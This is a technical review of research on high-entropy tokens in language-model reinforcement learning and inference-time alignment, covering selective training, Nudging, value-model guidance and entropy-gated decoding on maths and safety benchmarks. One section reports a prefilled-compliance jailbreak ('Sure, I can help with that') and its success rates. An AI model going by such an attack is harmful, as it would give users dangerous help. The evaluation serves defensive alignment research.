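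The better evidence comes from runs with three seeds, in which the entropy-based weights beat DAPO by an average of 10.5 points on AIME 2024 and 9.1 on AIME 2025. The worst of these runs beat the best DAPO run on both tests. The method produces longer answers, so it trained on 2.1 times as many tokens as DAPO, but it still led when Zhao and colleagues compared the two after equal numbers of training tokens. Besides weighting tokens by entropy, the method reduces the influence of correct answers to problems that the model usually solves. Emphasising uncertain tokens can therefore help as part of a larger method, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the entropy ranking.

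### How much of the outcome depends on uncertain tokens?

Zhao and colleagues also measured directly how token choices affect the final answer. At sampled positions in answers from Qwen3-8B-Base, they tried several next tokens, generated continuations from each, and checked the final answers. Their "forking value" is the variance in the chance of a correct answer across the possible next tokens. This is the same variance of value that determines the effect of guidance, with the chance of a correct answer as the value.

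Forking values have a useful property. If the model's chance of solving a problem is $p$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \text{forking value}_t\Big] = p\,(1-p)$$

Each token raises or lowers the chance of success, and by the end of the answer that chance is 0 or 1. The changes are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the final outcome. For a problem that the model solves half the time, the forking values along an answer add up to 0.25 on average, however long the answer is. If a few tokens account for most of that total, the rest can have only small effects.

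In correct answers, the most uncertain 10% of tokens held half of the forking value, and the most uncertain 20% held 68%. In wrong answers, the top 20% held 63%. This supports the idea that uncertain tokens matter more, but about a third of the outcome still depends on the other 80% of tokens. Each of those has about an eighth of the effect of a token in the top 20%, but there are four times as many of them.

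The forking value multiplies the probability that two independent draws from the next-token distribution give different tokens, $1-\sum_v p(v)^2$, by a measure of how much the chance of success differs when they do. The first factor fell steadily from the most to the least uncertain tokens. The second was roughly constant over most of the range that Zhao and colleagues could measure, but about six times as high in the most uncertain 0.25% of tokens, which is about two tokens per response. Apart from those few tokens, a different choice has about the same effect at a very uncertain position as at a moderately uncertain one, so uncertain tokens matter more mainly because the model is more likely to choose differently there.

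### Correct and incorrect answers

A training update at an uncertain token can make the chosen token more or less likely, depending on whether the answer was right. He and colleagues divided tokens into four types, by whether the answer was correct and whether the token's entropy was above or below the average for that group of answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one type at a time and measured its average accuracy over 32 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, as well as the share of problems it solved at least once in those attempts.

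Training on confident tokens in correct answers eventually reached the same average accuracy as training on uncertain ones, but took 5.5 times as many steps. It also made the model's answers less varied. The share of problems solved at least once was 12% lower, and with 256 attempts it fell below the base model's. For wrong answers, training on uncertain tokens converged about 1.5 times as fast as training on confident ones and reached a higher average accuracy.

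Training on confident tokens makes the model more likely to repeat solutions it already finds, which can raise average accuracy but reduce its chance of solving harder problems. Some of the learning may also happen indirectly, through the weights that all token positions share.

He and colleagues also used DAPO to compare training on only high-entropy tokens with training on all tokens. Across six benchmarks, the selective method scored slightly higher on average with the 7B model (47.9% against 47.2%) but lower with a 1.5B reasoning model (53.7% against 55.1%). At 7B, it also reduced the share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once from 67.4% to 58.1%. This result goes against Wang and colleagues' suggestion that selective training works by encouraging the model to explore different solutions. The best average for both models came from He and colleagues' own method, which trains on every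 token but strengthens the updates at uncertain tokens and weakens those at confident ones.

Stronger updates at uncertain tokens aren't always better, since *Taming the Thinker* reports an improvement from nearly the opposite approach. Its method reduces the advantage of the most uncertain tokens in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones, which weakens or even reverses the usual update at those tokens. After training on 2,500 problems, a 7B model that already wrote long chains of reasoning averaged 72.1% on twelve mathematics benchmarks, against 69.6% with DAPO, and its answers were 17% shorter. The method was meant to prevent unnecessary deliberation, and a model that starts with long answers may benefit from different updates than a base model does.

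Entropy may also be an incomplete criterion for choosing tokens, because the size of the gradient depends on the probability of the token the model wrote. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) found that this probability tends to fall as entropy rises in two small Qwen2.5 models, so the two criteria often select the same tokens. It proposes combining them in an index of how surprising the chosen token was relative to the whole distribution. Unlike entropy, such an index can distinguish a likely token from an unlikely one at the same uncertain position.

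### Where ordinary training changes the predictions

Selective training tests which tokens a model can learn from, while comparing a model before and after ordinary training shows what that training changes. *Sparse but Critical* compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained with reinforcement learning. One used DAPO, and the other, SimpleRL, used GRPO with tighter limits on how much the model could change. Each trained model wrote solutions to AIME problems, and the study measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence (maximum possible value 0.693) between its next-token distribution and the base model's at every position.

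The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The comparison used truncated distributions, which leave out the least likely tokens and can hide small changes, but the pattern held with estimates of the full distributions. Changes were more common at the beginning of an answer and, to a lesser extent, at the end. They depended more on context than on the word itself. "The" was one of the most frequent tokens at changed positions, but the distribution barely changed at most of its occurrences.

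The study divided positions at a divergence of 0.1, which requires a large shift, such as an even choice between two tokens moving to about 90% and 10%, or a token at 99% falling to about 70%. Below this threshold, the base model was confident at most positions, though uncertain at some. Above it, positions were mostly uncertain for SimpleRL, while DAPO made large changes to both uncertain and confident predictions.

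A cap on how fast a token can gain probability seems to be part of the reason reinforcement learning acts mainly on uncertain tokens. GRPO and DAPO stop pushing a token's probability up once it exceeds a set multiple of what it was when the model wrote the answer. The multiple is usually 1.2, but DAPO uses 1.28. If every update took a token exactly to the cap, going from 1% to 50% would take 22 updates at 1.2 and 16 at 1.28. In a comparison of two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the higher cap led to more large changes at positions where the base model had been confident. The developer's choice of cap therefore partly determines how far reinforcement learning is confined to uncertain tokens.

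Even the large changes seldom raised a low-ranked token to first place. At positions above the threshold, the trained model's first choice was already among the base model's top three in more than 80% of cases for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. A token can rank second with a probability of only 1%, so these figures don't show that the base model was uncertain.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a much closer link with entropy in a small test. Qwen3-14B continued 32 mathematics prompts for 64 tokens each, always choosing its most likely token, for a total of 2,048 tokens. Verma calculated how much reinforcement learning had changed the log-probability of each token. The rank correlation between this change and the base model's entropy was 0.95. The most uncertain 10% of tokens accounted for 70.3% of the total change, and the most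 uncertain half for 99.8%.

Most of that correlation could come from the softmax, because even a uniform shift in the log-odds would change uncertain tokens most. The test gives stronger evidence that training did not often overturn the base model's confident choices. If it had, the log-probabilities of those choices would have dropped sharply, and the confident half of the tokens would have contributed more than 0.2% of the total. But the test covers only one trained model and the first 64 tokens of each continuation.

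### Swapping tokens between the two models

The few predictions that reinforcement learning changes could still be unimportant. *Sparse but Critical* tests whether they matter by swapping tokens between the base model and the trained model. One model writes the answer, and both compute their distributions at each position. If the divergence exceeds a threshold, the other model supplies the token, and the first model continues from there. In the forward test, the base model writes and the trained model supplies the swapped tokens. The reverse test switches these roles.

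The table shows how many swaps it took to raise the base model to about the trained model's accuracy, or to lower the trained model to about the base model's. It includes only swaps in which the second model supplied a different token.

| Trained model and benchmark | Direction | Tokens swapped per answer | Share of tokens | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | Forward | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2 | above 25 |
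| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | Reverse | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5 | below 8.3 |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | Forward | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2 | above 44 |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | Reverse | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8 | below 8.5 |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | Forward | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3 | above 14 |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | Reverse | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7 | below 4 |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | Forward | 230 | 6.5% | 5.0 | above 33 |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | Reverse | 181 | 9.9% | 32.0 | below 4.5 |

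Part of this result follows from how the test selects positions. Swapping tokens where the two models have the same distribution makes no difference on average, so using the trained model wherever they diverge at all would be equivalent to using it throughout. The test also shows that small divergences can be ignored. The base model can write more than 90% of an answer and still reach the trained model's accuracy if the trained model supplies the tokens where they disagree most. This goes further than comparing distributions on a finished text, because the base model has to continue its own answer after each swap.

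The swaps are a small share of the text, but 280 is still a lot of decisions. Accuracy rose and fell gradually as more swaps were permitted, so the benefits of training seem to be spread over many choices. The first few swaps already had a measurable effect.

The reverse test is harder to interpret. With SimpleRL on AIME 2025, it reduced accuracy from 12.7% to below 4%, which is lower than the base model's 5.3%. The inserted tokens may therefore undo the training and also disrupt reasoning that the trained model would otherwise have completed. Most of them looked plausible, and many seemed interchangeable with the tokens they replaced, so readers can't reliably tell which words matter.

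Neither direction uses entropy. The test requires a trained model to find the positions, and the base model's uncertainty at a position does not affect whether it is selected.

### Other models and other subjects

Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models solving mathematical problems. The comparison of distributions has the widest support, because *Sparse but Critical* also found similarly sparse changes in Mistral-Small-24B and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

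The evidence for selective training is narrower. Wang and colleagues trained 32B models on mathematics, then tested them on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The models trained on only the 10% or 20% of tokens with the highest entropy did better than the one trained on all tokens. This suggests that the benefit carries over to programming, but the experiment didn't test selective training on programming problems.

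Wang and colleagues also tried Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open model. It initially solved only about 1% of the training problems, so they trained it to imitate 10,000 correct solutions from Qwen3-32B before starting reinforcement learning. Selective training again performed better, but both versions scored so low on AIME that they consider the result less convincing than those for Qwen. The Llama model's starting point also came partly from Qwen, whose solutions it had imitated.

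The best share of tokens to train on may differ between model families. Zhao and colleagues ranked tokens from highest to lowest entropy in eight models and measured how quickly the probability that two draws of the next token differ falls along the ranking. This probability halved with every 7% to 11% of the ranking in Qwen models other than Qwen3-8B-Base, but with every 27% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On these fitted curves, the top 20% of tokens hold roughly 72% to 86% of the summed probability in those Qwen models but only about 44% in the Llama model, so training on the top 20% alone would discard much more of it in Llama.

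The right share of tokens can also change during training. In one of Zhao and colleagues' runs, uncertainty became concentrated in fewer tokens for correct answers and spread over more tokens for wrong ones.

All the selective training experiments reward correct answers to mathematical problems. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests could require large changes to confident predictions, such as the first word of a reply. The experiments therefore don't show whether training only on uncertain tokens would be enough to teach refusal.

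### Few tokens or uncertain tokens?

The evidence that reinforcement learning changes few predictions is stronger than the evidence that it changes uncertain ones. A training method that changes fewer predictions does not necessarily concentrate its changes on uncertain ones. In *Sparse but Critical*, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, changed many more positions than the reinforcement learning method DAPO, and it did so throughout the answer. Yet its changes were more concentrated at positions where the base model was uncertain than DAPO's were. Part of this difference may come from the text used for the comparison, since the base model can be unusually uncertain on a fine-tuned model's answers.

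Training can also leave most uncertain predictions unchanged. SimpleRL noticeably changed fewer than 2% of positions. Suppose an entropy gate opens at the most uncertain 20% of positions. Even if every change fell within that 20%, the trained and base models would nearly agree at no less than 90% of the positions where the gate opens. For DAPO, the same gate would also stay closed at some positions where training had overturned a confident prediction.

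## Can a base model be aligned by guiding only its uncertain tokens?

Guiding a capable base model only at its uncertain tokens can make it follow instructions about as well as a model with full alignment training, and can make it much less likely to comply with harmful requests. Most of the evidence comes from Nudging, which inserts words from a small aligned model, and Sparse Inference-time Alignment, which uses a value model to choose among the base model's own candidates. The best intervention rate for the value-model method ranges from 20% to 80%, so fewer interventions aren't always better. Weaker base models stay well behind their trained versions, whether the guidance is selective or dense.

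### What alignment training changes

Both methods build on *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), which compared base and chat models. The researchers had chat models answer 1,000 requests, then gave the base model the same text and checked how highly it ranked each token of the answer. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The others were mostly words that set the tone or structure of a reply, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or words used in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

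The models mostly agreed on the tokens that stated facts. In one example, the base model could supply the correct dog breed, Chihuahua, once the answer began "Thank you for asking! The". Lin and colleagues saw this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment training mainly teaches it a style and format.

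The base model was given text that the chat model had written, so its agreement with the chat model late in an answer may depend on the chat model's earlier choices. If so, a few well-placed words might be enough to align the base model, but testing that requires generating new text. "Stylistic" words can also matter a great deal. A reply to a dangerous request will probably go very differently if it opens with "Sorry" than if it opens with "Sure".

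Later studies narrowed the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that a handful of training examples taught a model the right style, but its accuracy in mathematics and multi-step questions kept rising with more examples. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that superficial changes were enough to make a base model safe and non-toxic but left a gap in mathematics and truthfulness. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports a similar division in a model with one billion parameters, where a few examples taught the model the form of an answer and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning.

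Reasoning models also keep differing from base models later into a response than chat models do. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a 32B reasoning model with two 1.5B models that had no reasoning training. The share of positions where their most likely next tokens differed fell to about 20% early in the response, then rose to about 30% and stayed there. Model size doesn't seem to be the main cause, since a 1.5B reasoning model agreed closely with the 32B one throughout. Lin and colleagues' figures imply a share of 22% for chat models, which is not much lower, but for reasoning models the difference doesn't fade as the response continues. Guiding only the first few words is therefore less likely to make a base model behave like a reasoning model than like a chat model.

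### Borrowing words from a smaller model

Fei and colleagues tested whether a base model's uncertainty could predict where a chat model would pick a different token. They compared Llama-2-70b with its chat version on school mathematics problems. When the base model's top token had a probability below 0.1, the two models disagreed more than 90% of the time. The top token's probability was below 0.5 at 11% of positions, and these included over 80% of the positions they call alignment-related, where the chat model's top token is not among the base model's top three.

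That threshold also flags many positions that need no guidance. If 5% of positions are alignment-related and the threshold catches 80% of them, those make up 4% of all positions and only about four in eleven of the flagged ones. A needless insertion may do little harm, though, if the base model might have written the small model's word anyway.

Nudging turns this finding into a procedure for generating text:

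1. The base model writes until its top-token probability falls below the threshold.
2. The small aligned model reads the request and the text so far, and drafts up to 16 tokens.
3. If the draft reaches the end of the response, the software adds all of it and stops.
4. Otherwise, the software keeps only the first word of the draft, and the base model resumes.

The small model supplies whole words because the base model can extend a single token into a different word. When the small model contributed only the token "Sure", Llama-2 often continued it as "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer. The small model also decides when to stop, which base models do badly.

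Fei and colleagues tested the method on eleven benchmarks covering mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles and general knowledge. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The "three examples" column gives the base model's accuracy without nudging but with three example answers in its prompt.

| Base model | Small aligned model | Base alone | Base with three examples | Small model alone | Large aligned model | Nudging |
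|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b | Llama-2-7b-chat | 33.8 | 46.6 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemma-2-27b | Gemma-2-2b-it | 12.4 | 59.8 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 70.3 |
| OLMo-7b | OLMo-1b-it | 28.9 | 16.2 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 40.8 |

The base models' own scores understate their ability because the models often answered the question and then invented new ones. In the mathematics tests, the scoring program took the last number in the response, so it could mark a correct answer wrong if the model kept writing. Adding three examples to the prompt raised Gemma-2-27b from 12.4% to 59.8%, which reduces nudging's advantage to about 10 points. The same examples hurt OLMo, which began refusing harmless questions.

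When asked which way up a coin was after a described series of flips, the large aligned models tended to answer that the chance was 50%. With Llama-2, nudging scored 57.4% on these puzzles, against 38.3% for the large chat model, so part of its lead comes from avoiding this mistake.

Even so, the two models together can do much better than either alone. When asked to join the last letters of several words, Gemma-2-27b scored 6.7% and the small model 4.7%, but nudging scored 86%. The small model presumably set out the steps and the large one carried them out. This fits the finding that a larger base model improved results substantially, while a larger nudging model barely helped. The models can also come from different families. With words from Llama-2-7b-chat, Gemma-2-27b solved 65.3% of the school mathematics problems, against 48.5% for Llama-2-70b-chat. But the method needs a base model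 that is better at the task than the small nudging model, and in the Llama-3 family nudging often did worse than the small aligned model alone.

In most of the tests, the small model supplied about 10% of the tokens. On open-ended requests, the share was 5.5% for Gemma-2, 15.7% for Llama-2 and 17.9% for OLMo. GPT-4o rated the resulting answers about as highly as those of the large aligned models, and rated replies to malicious requests as much safer than the base models'. The three-example prompt did about as well as nudging on open-ended requests, so the advantage of nudging is mainly in tasks with a definite answer. Fei and colleagues use "alignment" mostly to mean following instructions, and they leave open whether nudging helps with broader concerns such as human values or hallucination.

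They also compared nudging with two methods that intervene at every token. One averages the large and small models' probabilities. The other, proxy tuning, measures how alignment training changed a small model's predictions and applies the same change to the large one. On a smaller set of questions, nudging averaged 58.0% with Llama-2, against 48.0% for averaging and 53.2% for proxy tuning. It also scored highest in the other two model families. The methods also differ in how they choose each token, so these results don't isolate the benefit of intervening only at uncertain tokens. The exact threshold seems to matter little, since any value from 0.2 to 0.5 worked well.

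Nudging is also fast. When each model call reprocessed the whole text, 100 math problems took 286 seconds with nudging, 3,026 with averaging and 5,330 with proxy tuning. A version that stores earlier computations ran at 87% of the base model's normal speed.

### What the inserted words do

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, repeated the procedure with Llama-3-70B as the base model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct as its helper. They measured how predictable the text became using a "branching factor", the effective number of choices per token, calculated as $e$ raised to the average token entropy. Alignment training can reduce it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response, a fall in entropy from about 2.5 nats to 0.18.

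Most of the insertions came early, and the base model's later text became more predictable. Yang and colleagues conclude that a few stylistic words can lead a base model to write the kind of predictable text that aligned models write. Some of this increase in predictability would probably have happened without any insertions, because in their other tests the branching factor usually fell as a model continued its own text, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. The experiment also didn't measure quality, and more predictable text isn't necessarily better.

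If most of the useful words come early, guiding only the opening might be enough. In *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025), a small aligned model writes the beginning of the response and a large base model writes the rest.

### Guiding with a value model

Hu and colleagues' Sparse Inference-time Alignment guides the base model with a value model instead of borrowing words from an aligned model. When next-token entropy is high enough, the value model scores the base model's ten most likely tokens, and the exponential rule uses those scores to reweight them.

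To train the value model, they collected about 117,000 responses and had a reward model give each one a score $R$. The usual training method penalises the difference between that score and the predicted value $V_t$ at every token:

$$L_{\text{token}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(V_t - R)^2$$

Hu and colleagues instead penalise only the difference between the score and the average of the predicted values:

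$$L_{\text{response}} = \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}V_t - R\Big)^2$$

Suppose a two-token response has a reward of 5. The token-level loss is zero only if both values are 5. The response-level loss is also zero for values of 2 and 8, so the model can score a weak token lower than a strong one.

In theory, with enough data, a model trained with the token-level loss learns to predict the average reward of all training responses that share the same beginning, which is close to what the exponential rule requires. The response-level loss does not guarantee this, because many different sets of values fit the data equally well.

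The response-level loss worked better in practice. When the value model guided every token of Qwen3-1.7B, the average reward on harmful prompts rose from −6.5 without guidance to 13.0 with the token-level loss and 16.3 with the response-level loss. On everyday requests, it rose from 1.8 to 3.1 and 5.5, respectively. This is probably because value models trained with the token-level loss gave nearly the same value to every token after the first few, so they were little help in choosing between candidates.

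In another test, Hu and colleagues inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple" halfway through ordinary responses. The Qwen value model scored the nonsense words 4.8 standard deviations below the rest of the response when trained with the response-level loss, compared with 1.3 when trained with the token-level loss. An accurate forecast of the final reward would probably stay low after the nonsense, because the nonsense is still part of the response, but a model does better on this test if its scores recover. The value model may therefore have learned to judge the quality of the text at each point more than to predict the final reward.

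### Comparing gates

The same paper has the most direct test of where to intervene. Hu and colleagues kept the value model fixed and varied only the gate, using 100 harmful prompts and 100 everyday requests. They tried four kinds of gate, each at a range of intervention rates:

- random, which opens with a fixed probability at every token
- positional, which opens only for a set number of tokens at the start
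- attention-based, which opens when the model is drawing on more distant parts of the text
- entropy-based, which opens when the model is uncertain

Gating by entropy gave the best results at almost every rate, for both Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. A positional gate was competitive at low rates on harmful prompts, where the uncertain tokens also tend to come early, but it soon stopped improving and did worse on everyday requests. The attention-based gates were inconsistent, and a gate that compared each token's entropy with the previous token's did worse than plain entropy.

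The random gate did poorly, so a low intervention rate isn't enough by itself. But this doesn't prove that uncertain tokens have more influence on the outcome. The model is confident about most tokens, and guidance usually changes their probabilities very little, so a random gate changes the model's predictions much less than an entropy gate does at the same intervention rate. Comparing the gates at the same total KL divergence would separate the effect of token choice from the effect of the amount of guidance.

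The comparison with dense guidance is more informative on this point, because dense guidance also acts at every token that an entropy gate selects. If selective guidance scores higher, the extra interventions must lower the score.

### How many tokens need guidance?

In the main experiments, Hu and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion. They used 330 harmful instructions from HEx-PHI, 805 everyday requests from AlpacaEval, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which are designed to elicit common misconceptions. For nearly all the models, the best intervention rate was between 20% and 80%.

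At the upper end of that range, the guided tokens are no longer a minority, but much lower rates were often good enough. Guiding about 20% of tokens usually matched using the same value model to pick the best of eight complete responses. At 20% to 40%, the Qwen3 base models matched or beat their instruction-trained versions on most of the benchmarks. Low rates also save computation. Scoring ten candidates at every token takes about ten value-model evaluations per token, while a gate that opens at 20% of tokens needs an average of two.

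The best entropy threshold was close to 1.0 nat for all the models and tasks, but it produced different intervention rates. Harmful prompts made the base models more uncertain, so more tokens exceeded the threshold and the best intervention rate was higher. A developer could therefore use one threshold for everything without knowing which requests are harmful. This works only if the model is uncertain when it is about to comply with a harmful request.

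A small value model can also guide a larger language model. Value models with 4 billion parameters worked well for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, as did one with 3 billion for Llama-3.1-8B. The best rates were often lower than when the two models were the same size. Selective guidance also tolerated higher strengths than dense guidance did.

Hu and colleagues identified the best rates on the same benchmarks they used to report the results. Selective guidance has many settings to dense guidance's one, and the best of many noisy scores will tend to beat a single score by chance. Small advantages over dense guidance are therefore weak evidence that selective guidance works better.

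### A second judge

The choice of judge could also have favoured the method. One reward model supplied the training scores and another graded the results, but both belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and may share preferences that other judges don't. Hu and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o to rate responses to 100 prompts from each of two benchmarks on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Model and benchmark | Base | Instruction-trained | Dense guidance | Selective guidance |
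|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful prompts | 3.27 | 5.61 | 8.11 | 8.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmful prompts | 6.63 | 8.84 | 9.56 | 9.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful prompts | 1.53 | 9.04 | 5.49 | 5.33 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, everyday requests | 6.66 | 6.95 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
| Qwen3-4B, everyday requests | 7.17 | 7.62 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, everyday requests | 3.99 | 7.37 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

Selective guidance also keeps nearly all the benefit of dense guidance in GPT-4o's ratings. On harmful prompts, the two differ by at most 0.22 points. On everyday requests, selective guidance scores slightly higher for all three models, but the gap exceeds 0.2 only for Qwen3-4B, where it is 0.51.

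The ratings are weaker evidence that guidance can replace alignment training. The Qwen3 base models already scored within half a point of their instruction-trained versions on everyday requests, so guidance could add little. They also seem to have learned to act as assistants before any alignment training. When asked for help breaking into a company's database, the unguided Qwen3-4B base model refused and called itself "an AI language model programmed by OpenAI", probably because it had seen chatbot transcripts during pretraining.

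Guidance closed only part of the gap between the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B. Hu and colleagues report that the guided Llama base models matched their instruction-trained versions on safety but fell short on helpfulness and honesty. But GPT-4o also rated the guided model well below the instruction-trained one on harmful prompts, 5.33 against 9.04, and the Skywork judge scored it lower on the same prompts.

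They attribute the shortfall to the poor writing of the Llama base models, which repeated three-word phrases much more often than the Qwen models did and often copied the prompt. When asked how to wrap a present, Llama-3.2-1B began by repeating the question twice. The gate is unlikely to be the cause, since dense guidance of the 3B model scored about the same as selective guidance. A method that only reweights the base model's ten most likely tokens depends heavily on at least one of them being good.

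### Choosing the replacement with gradients

A reward model can suggest a replacement token without a small aligned model or a specially trained value model. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) applies this method to models that already have alignment training, so its results are more about repairing an aligned model than aligning a base model.

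The language model writes a segment of text, always taking its most likely token, until the entropy exceeds a threshold. The reward model scores the segment and computes how sensitive the score is to the segment's first token. This gradient gives an estimate, for each possible replacement, of how much the reward would change, without having to try them all. The method inserts the most promising token and has the language model rewrite the segment from there. After up to eight versions, it keeps the one with the highest reward and moves on. (As printed, the paper's formula would select the token expected to lower the reward most, which looks like a sign error.)

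The hardest safety test used harmful prompts with the start of a compliant answer already filled in ("Sure, I can help with that"). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a harmful answer in 54.0% of cases, and the gradient method reduced this to 26.2%. Choosing the best of 64 complete responses reduced it only to 34.3%. Refusals of harmless questions also fell with the gradient method, from 6.0% to 3.6%, so it wasn't simply refusing everything. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a weaker reward model, the rate of harmful answers fell much less, from 67.8% to 59.4%.

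More than half of the reduction in harmful answers came from generating several versions and keeping the best. When Lin and Zhang sampled the alternative segments from the language model instead of using gradients, harmful answers still fell to 38%. Replacing entropy with the top token's probability raised the rate of harmful answers from 26% to 32%. This favours entropy as the measure of uncertainty, although the two measures may also have triggered guidance at different rates.

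Lin and Zhang also varied the entropy threshold on the first 100 harmful prompts:

| Entropy threshold (nats) | Inserted tokens (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.2 | 25 |
| 1.0 | 13.8 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 9.7 | 26 |
| 2.0 | 6.3 | 38 |
| 2.5 | 3.1 | 38 |

The share of inserted tokens understates how much the method intervenes. The reward model chooses among up to eight versions of every segment, so it also influences the tokens between insertions. A nudging rate of 9.7% in this method is not equivalent to the same intervention rate in the other two.

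Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 added many more insertions but hardly reduced harmful answers. About a quarter of the attacks still succeeded, so intervening more often at uncertain tokens doesn't seem to help in those cases.

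## Does intervening only at uncertain tokens improve reasoning?

Intervening only at uncertain tokens often raises a model's accuracy on reasoning problems by a few points without any training, but many of the reported gains are close in size to the noise in the tests. Researchers have tried making the choice of token more random, pushing the model away from a deliberately bad prediction, and exploring several continuations at once. Pushing the model in this way at confident tokens tends to lower accuracy, and exploring several continuations there mostly wastes computation.

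### Separate temperatures

Wang and colleagues, who trained models on the most uncertain fifth of tokens, also tested an ordinary Qwen3-8B model using one temperature for tokens with an entropy above 0.672 nats and another for the rest. They held one temperature at 1, varied the other, and measured the average score on AIME 2024 and 2025.

Moderately raising the temperature at uncertain tokens improved the score, and lowering it there hurt the score. Raising the temperature at confident tokens gave much worse results and could turn the output into nonsense.

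Suppose an uncertain position has two plausible tokens, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes these to 0.55 and 0.45, so the model still chooses between the same two tokens. At a confident position, such as the end of a word, the same increase makes the model more likely to pick a wrong token, which it then has to continue from.

If one token has 99% of the probability and the other 1% is spread evenly over 10,000 tokens, a temperature of 2 reduces the top token's probability to 9%. Unlikely tokens also gain probability at uncertain positions, which may be why only moderate temperature increases helped there.

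The comparison isn't quite even, because about four times as many tokens fall below the entropy threshold as above it, so raising the temperature at confident tokens disturbs much more of the text. Lowering the temperature did less damage at confident tokens than at uncertain ones, which is unsurprising because the probabilities at confident tokens can hardly become more extreme.

Raising the temperature at uncertain tokens helped, which is the more informative result. A higher temperature shifts probability from likelier candidates to less likely ones without changing their order. A slight increase can therefore raise the chance of a correct answer only if, on average across those positions, the less likely candidates lead to correct answers more often than the likelier ones. The model's ranking must then be unreliable at many uncertain tokens, although many others involve only wording or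 formatting.

*ReSET* (2026) reports a similar test on a model compressed to a 4-bit number format. Lowering the temperature at confident tokens consistently improved accuracy, while at uncertain tokens only a moderate increase in temperature helped much. The study also found a weakness in fixed entropy thresholds. When the model is unsure about a whole step of reasoning, even digits can have high entropy, although only one digit is correct. A rule based on token entropy then treats wrong digits as reasonable alternatives.

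### Guidance away from an error prompt

*Less is More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Minimal Test-Time Intervention, which can change the order of the candidate tokens. The method uses classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation that compares a model's predictions under two different prompts and exaggerates the difference.

When the entropy exceeds a threshold, the software temporarily adds the words "OUTPUT ERROR" to the text and computes a second next-token distribution. The aim is to find out which tokens the model would favour if something had gone wrong, and then to avoid them. If $p$ is the normal distribution and $\bar p$ the one after the error prompt, the guided distribution is

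$$\ln \hat p(v) = \omega \ln p(v) + (1-\omega)\ln \bar p(v) + \text{constant}$$

with $\omega = 1.5$. This is the exponential rule again, with $\ln(p/\bar p)$ as the value and a strength of 0.5. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, but the error prompt changes them to 0.8 and 0.2. Guidance then gives the first token a probability of one third and the second two thirds.

Standard guidance keeps a second cache of computations for the whole text. This method puts its error prompt at the end of the text, so it can reuse the existing cache and process only two extra tokens at each guided position. On five benchmarks, Qwen3-14B took 4,547 seconds without guidance, 12,411 seconds with guidance at every token, and 4,551 seconds with guidance only at tokens above an entropy threshold of 1.0.

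The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 in percent, averaged over eight runs at a temperature of 0.6. The figures in brackets are intervention rates.

| Guidance | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Ling-mini-2.0 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 60.0 | 73.8 | 78.3 | 79.6 |
| Every token | 48.3 | 65.0 | 73.3 | 75.4 | 72.9 |
| Entropy above 0.1 | 57.1 (52%) | 65.0 (16%) | 76.6 (38%) | 79.6 (40%) | 82.9 (42%) |
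| Above 0.5 | 51.7 (37%) | 68.3 (7.6%) | 77.1 (23%) | 80.8 (24%) | 84.6 (26%) |
| Above 1.0 | 62.9 (21%) | 71.3 (1.4%) | 75.4 (8.0%) | 81.7 (8.2%) | 82.9 (9.0%) |
| Above 1.5 | 60.0 (13%) | 63.3 (0.2%) | 78.3 (1.9%) | 78.3 (2.0%) | 82.5 (2.2%) |
| Above 2.0 | 58.8 (6.9%) | 65.0 (0.01%) | 75.0 (0.3%) | 80.0 (0.3%) | 77.9 (0.3%) |

Dense guidance scored below no guidance for four of the five models, though the difference was negligible for Qwen3-8B. With the best threshold for each model, selective guidance scored 3.3 to 11.3 points above no guidance.

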